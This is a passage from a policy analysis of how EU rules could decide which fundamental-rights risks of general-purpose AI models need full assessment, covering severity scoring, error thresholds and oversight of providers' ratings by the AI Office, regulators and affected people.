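| Score rule | 7 | Weapons become required if likelihood rises to medium |
| Presumption | 4 | An exemption for manipulation becomes possible if irremediability falls to medium |

Under the score rule, only sexual images stay on the same side of the threshold whatever single change an assessor makes. The self-harm score drops from 18 to 9 if the assessor lowers likelihood from medium to low. That could happen if the provider tested only short conversations, so a provider could avoid a full assessment by doing a worse first test. Saeri and colleagues similarly warned that small changes in the wording of their severity scale could move a risk across the 10% chance of catastrophe they used as a reference point for comparing risks.

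The two-test rule is less fragile, but it gives a firm result only for the four risks with the top grade on all three tests. The disputes would be about cyber offence, manipulation, discrimination and leaked data. For discrimination, the result depends on whether a rejected job applicant can recover what she lost. If she finds an equivalent job within a month, a medium grade looks right. If she never learns that software rejected her, and dozens of employers use the same tool, a high grade is easier to defend. The provider could find evidence for either grade, and it knows in advance that a medium grade would mean less work.

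The fixed list is stable only because new evidence doesn't change it. If researchers showed that biased hiring tools had kept a million people out of work, signatories would still have to assess only the same four risks.

### Why scope separates so little

Seven of the eight risks are rated high for scope, more because of how many people use the model than because of the nature of the risks. If 200 million people use a model, a problem that affects one user in a hundred could affect two million people. Harms to people who don't use the model, such as fake sexual images, can also reach almost anyone when so many others have the tool.

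Cyber offence and discrimination pass the one-test rule only because of their scope. The other six risks would be required even without the scope test. A trivial harm could also pass on scope alone. If a model often gave recipes with too much salt, the harm to each person would be slight and easy to correct, but the rule would still require a full assessment of that risk because millions of the model's users cook.

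When scope is the only high rating, the regulator could also require at least medium scale. This would keep discrimination among the required risks and drop the salty recipes. The regulator could also count the share of a group that is affected, as Kernell and Veiberg do. That would help with a model that misunderstands one dialect, which may have a modest number of speakers, most of whom are affected.

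The two-test rule, which requires high ratings on two of scale, scope and irremediability, has the opposite problem because it can leave out grave harms when a model has few users. When scope is nearly always high, a risk usually needs only one other high rating. For a small model with 50,000 users, scope would never be high, so a risk would need high ratings on both scale and irremediability. A risk of death would still qualify, but a risk of grave harm that could be remedied would not. Assessment of the same fault could therefore be required for a popular model and discretionary for an obscure one. That may be a sensible way to spare small companies, but it departs from the UN guide.

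### A first look at every risk

All four evidence-based rules require a first look at every risk. Even the fixed list requires a quick look at the risks not on it, or nobody will know when the list is out of date.

This initial assessment can be short. For each right, the provider could write half a page on who might be harmed, how the model could contribute, what a simple test found and the resulting grades. To test for discrimination, it might run a few hundred altered CVs through the model. To test for leaked data, it might prompt the model with the opening lines of private documents. For self-harm, it might use scripted conversations, including some very long ones. These tests only need to show whether a full study is worth doing.

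Existing rules contain most of the parts such a rule would need. The Code has signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations, which can be automated, at points in a model's life that they choose in advance, such as when it reaches a certain amount of training or a new group of users. If the results are worrying, the signatory widens its assessment or starts the full process. But these evaluations are for systemic risks, so they might not cover a risk that the company had already screened out. The OECD advises companies to repeat their initial review regularly and after significant changes, such as starting work in a new country.

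Legislators have recently written a usable test for the credible path. Under the new ban on intimate images, a provider is responsible for a system that was not designed to make them if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Requiring the outcome to be reproducible would exclude a harm that one tester produced once and nobody could produce again, but include a fault that appears whenever someone uses a certain kind of prompt. This requirement would be too strict for weapons or loss of control, because a single success could cause a disaster.

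A quick assessment will miss some risks. Clean results in short tests are weak evidence that rare failures won't occur, and testers who have never lived under surveillance may not think of the ways a government could use the model. This is the main reason to treat "unknown" as high, and doing so also gives the provider a reason to find out.

### The two kinds of mistake

Any rule will sometimes exempt a risk that turns out to be severe, and sometimes require a full assessment of a risk that turns out to be mild. Exempting a severe risk can lead to somebody losing their life, their career or years of privacy, while assessing a mild one uses money and staff time and perhaps causes a few weeks' delay.

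The worse it is to miss a severe risk than to do an unnecessary assessment, the surer a regulator should be before it grants an exemption. Suppose that missing a severe risk is *k* times as bad as doing an unnecessary assessment, and that *p* is the chance that the risk is severe. The expected loss is *p* × *k* from an exemption and 1 − *p* from a requirement, so the regulator should require the assessment whenever *p* is greater than 1/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 5% if a missed risk is 19 times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

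Nobody can measure *k* precisely, and it differs between risks. It also depends on how often assessments prevent harm. If a full assessment would prevent the harm only half the time, a *k* of 19 falls to 9.5, and the threshold rises to about 10%. Providers have sometimes reported on a category of risk without studying its worst harms, as the platforms did under the Digital Services Act, and such an assessment might prevent nothing.

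Thirty unnecessary assessments before every release could also draw attention away from the serious risks, and might teach a company to fill in forms without thinking. Delaying a release can harm people too, if the new model would have given patients better advice than the old one. Article 7 accounts for this by including a system's benefits among its criteria. These concerns support a threshold well above zero, but they don't support treating an unnecessary assessment as equal to a missed one.

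The provider pays for an unnecessary assessment, while a missed risk mostly harms users and bystanders. In the survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts considered users and affected members of the public the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments the most responsible for them. The researchers also point out that a developer that slows down for safety bears the cost itself, while everyone benefits. A provider that chose its own threshold for assessment would therefore tend to set it too high, even if its staff were conscientious.

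Article 7 already makes it harder for the Commission to remove a use from the list than to add one. To add a use, the Commission has to show only that its risk matches that of the uses already listed. To remove one, it has to show both that the use no longer poses any significant risk and that removing it would not lower the overall level of protection. A rule for models could follow the same pattern, requiring stronger evidence from a provider to drop a risk it had assessed before than to add a new one.

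### Who could check the ratings

The provider has to make the first ratings, because before release it is often the only one with access to the model. Inside the company, the person who signs the ratings should not be the person who wants to launch the model. Similarly, under the Code, a signatory is presumed to have divided its responsibilities properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors systemic risk is not also in charge of research or product development.

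The AI Office could read all the ratings but could not repeat the work behind them. If 15 providers each released four models a year and briefly checked each model against 40 rights, the office would receive 2,400 short records a year. In July 2025, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand the unit responsible for AI safety to 100 people, but those staff would also have much other work. It would make sense for the office to start with the risks that providers had left out, since a company rarely has a reason to exaggerate a danger in its own product. The office could then pick a few exemptions at random and ask for the test results.

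The regulator could also compare providers' ratings. If nine providers rated the irremediability of leaked medical records as high and a tenth rated it as low, the tenth might have found a new way to undo the harm, but it should at least have to explain the difference. The regulator might even publish standard grades for the scale and irremediability of common harms, since a death is equally grave whichever company's chatbot contributed to it. Providers would then have to estimate only what differs between models, mainly scope and likelihood.

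Outside researchers can check some of those estimates after release. Signatories of the Code must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to a model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and generally cannot delay publication of the findings for more than 30 business days. But this access is for studying systemic risks, so if the provider has decided that discrimination is not one, researchers may have no right to test the model for it. A severity rule would need to extend this access to exempted risks, where a second opinion is most useful.

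Under the Digital Omnibus on AI, equality bodies and other public authorities that protect fundamental rights can now obtain documents created under the Act. They do so through the authorities that supervise AI products, which must request the documents from the company if necessary. It is unclear whether this covers the documents that model providers send to the AI Office. If it does, an anti-discrimination agency could read a provider's reasons for exempting hiring bias and compare them with the complaints it receives.

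People who could be harmed know best what a harm would do to their lives, but not how often a model would cause it. A panel of them could therefore reasonably be asked to review the grades for scale and irremediability, with scope and likelihood left mostly to the provider and the testers. The OECD suggests that companies consider letting some stakeholders take part in tests or review them, while taking business secrets into account. The Code mentions community consultations and regular dialogue with those affected, but only as examples of methods.

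This works only if people can see the ratings. A provider should keep the details of its weapons tests secret, because they could help an attacker. It has much less reason to hide its ratings for discrimination or self-harm, or the half-page of reasoning behind each one. If the provider in the example published its view that a rejected applicant can usually find other work, someone who had spent a year looking for work could dispute it.
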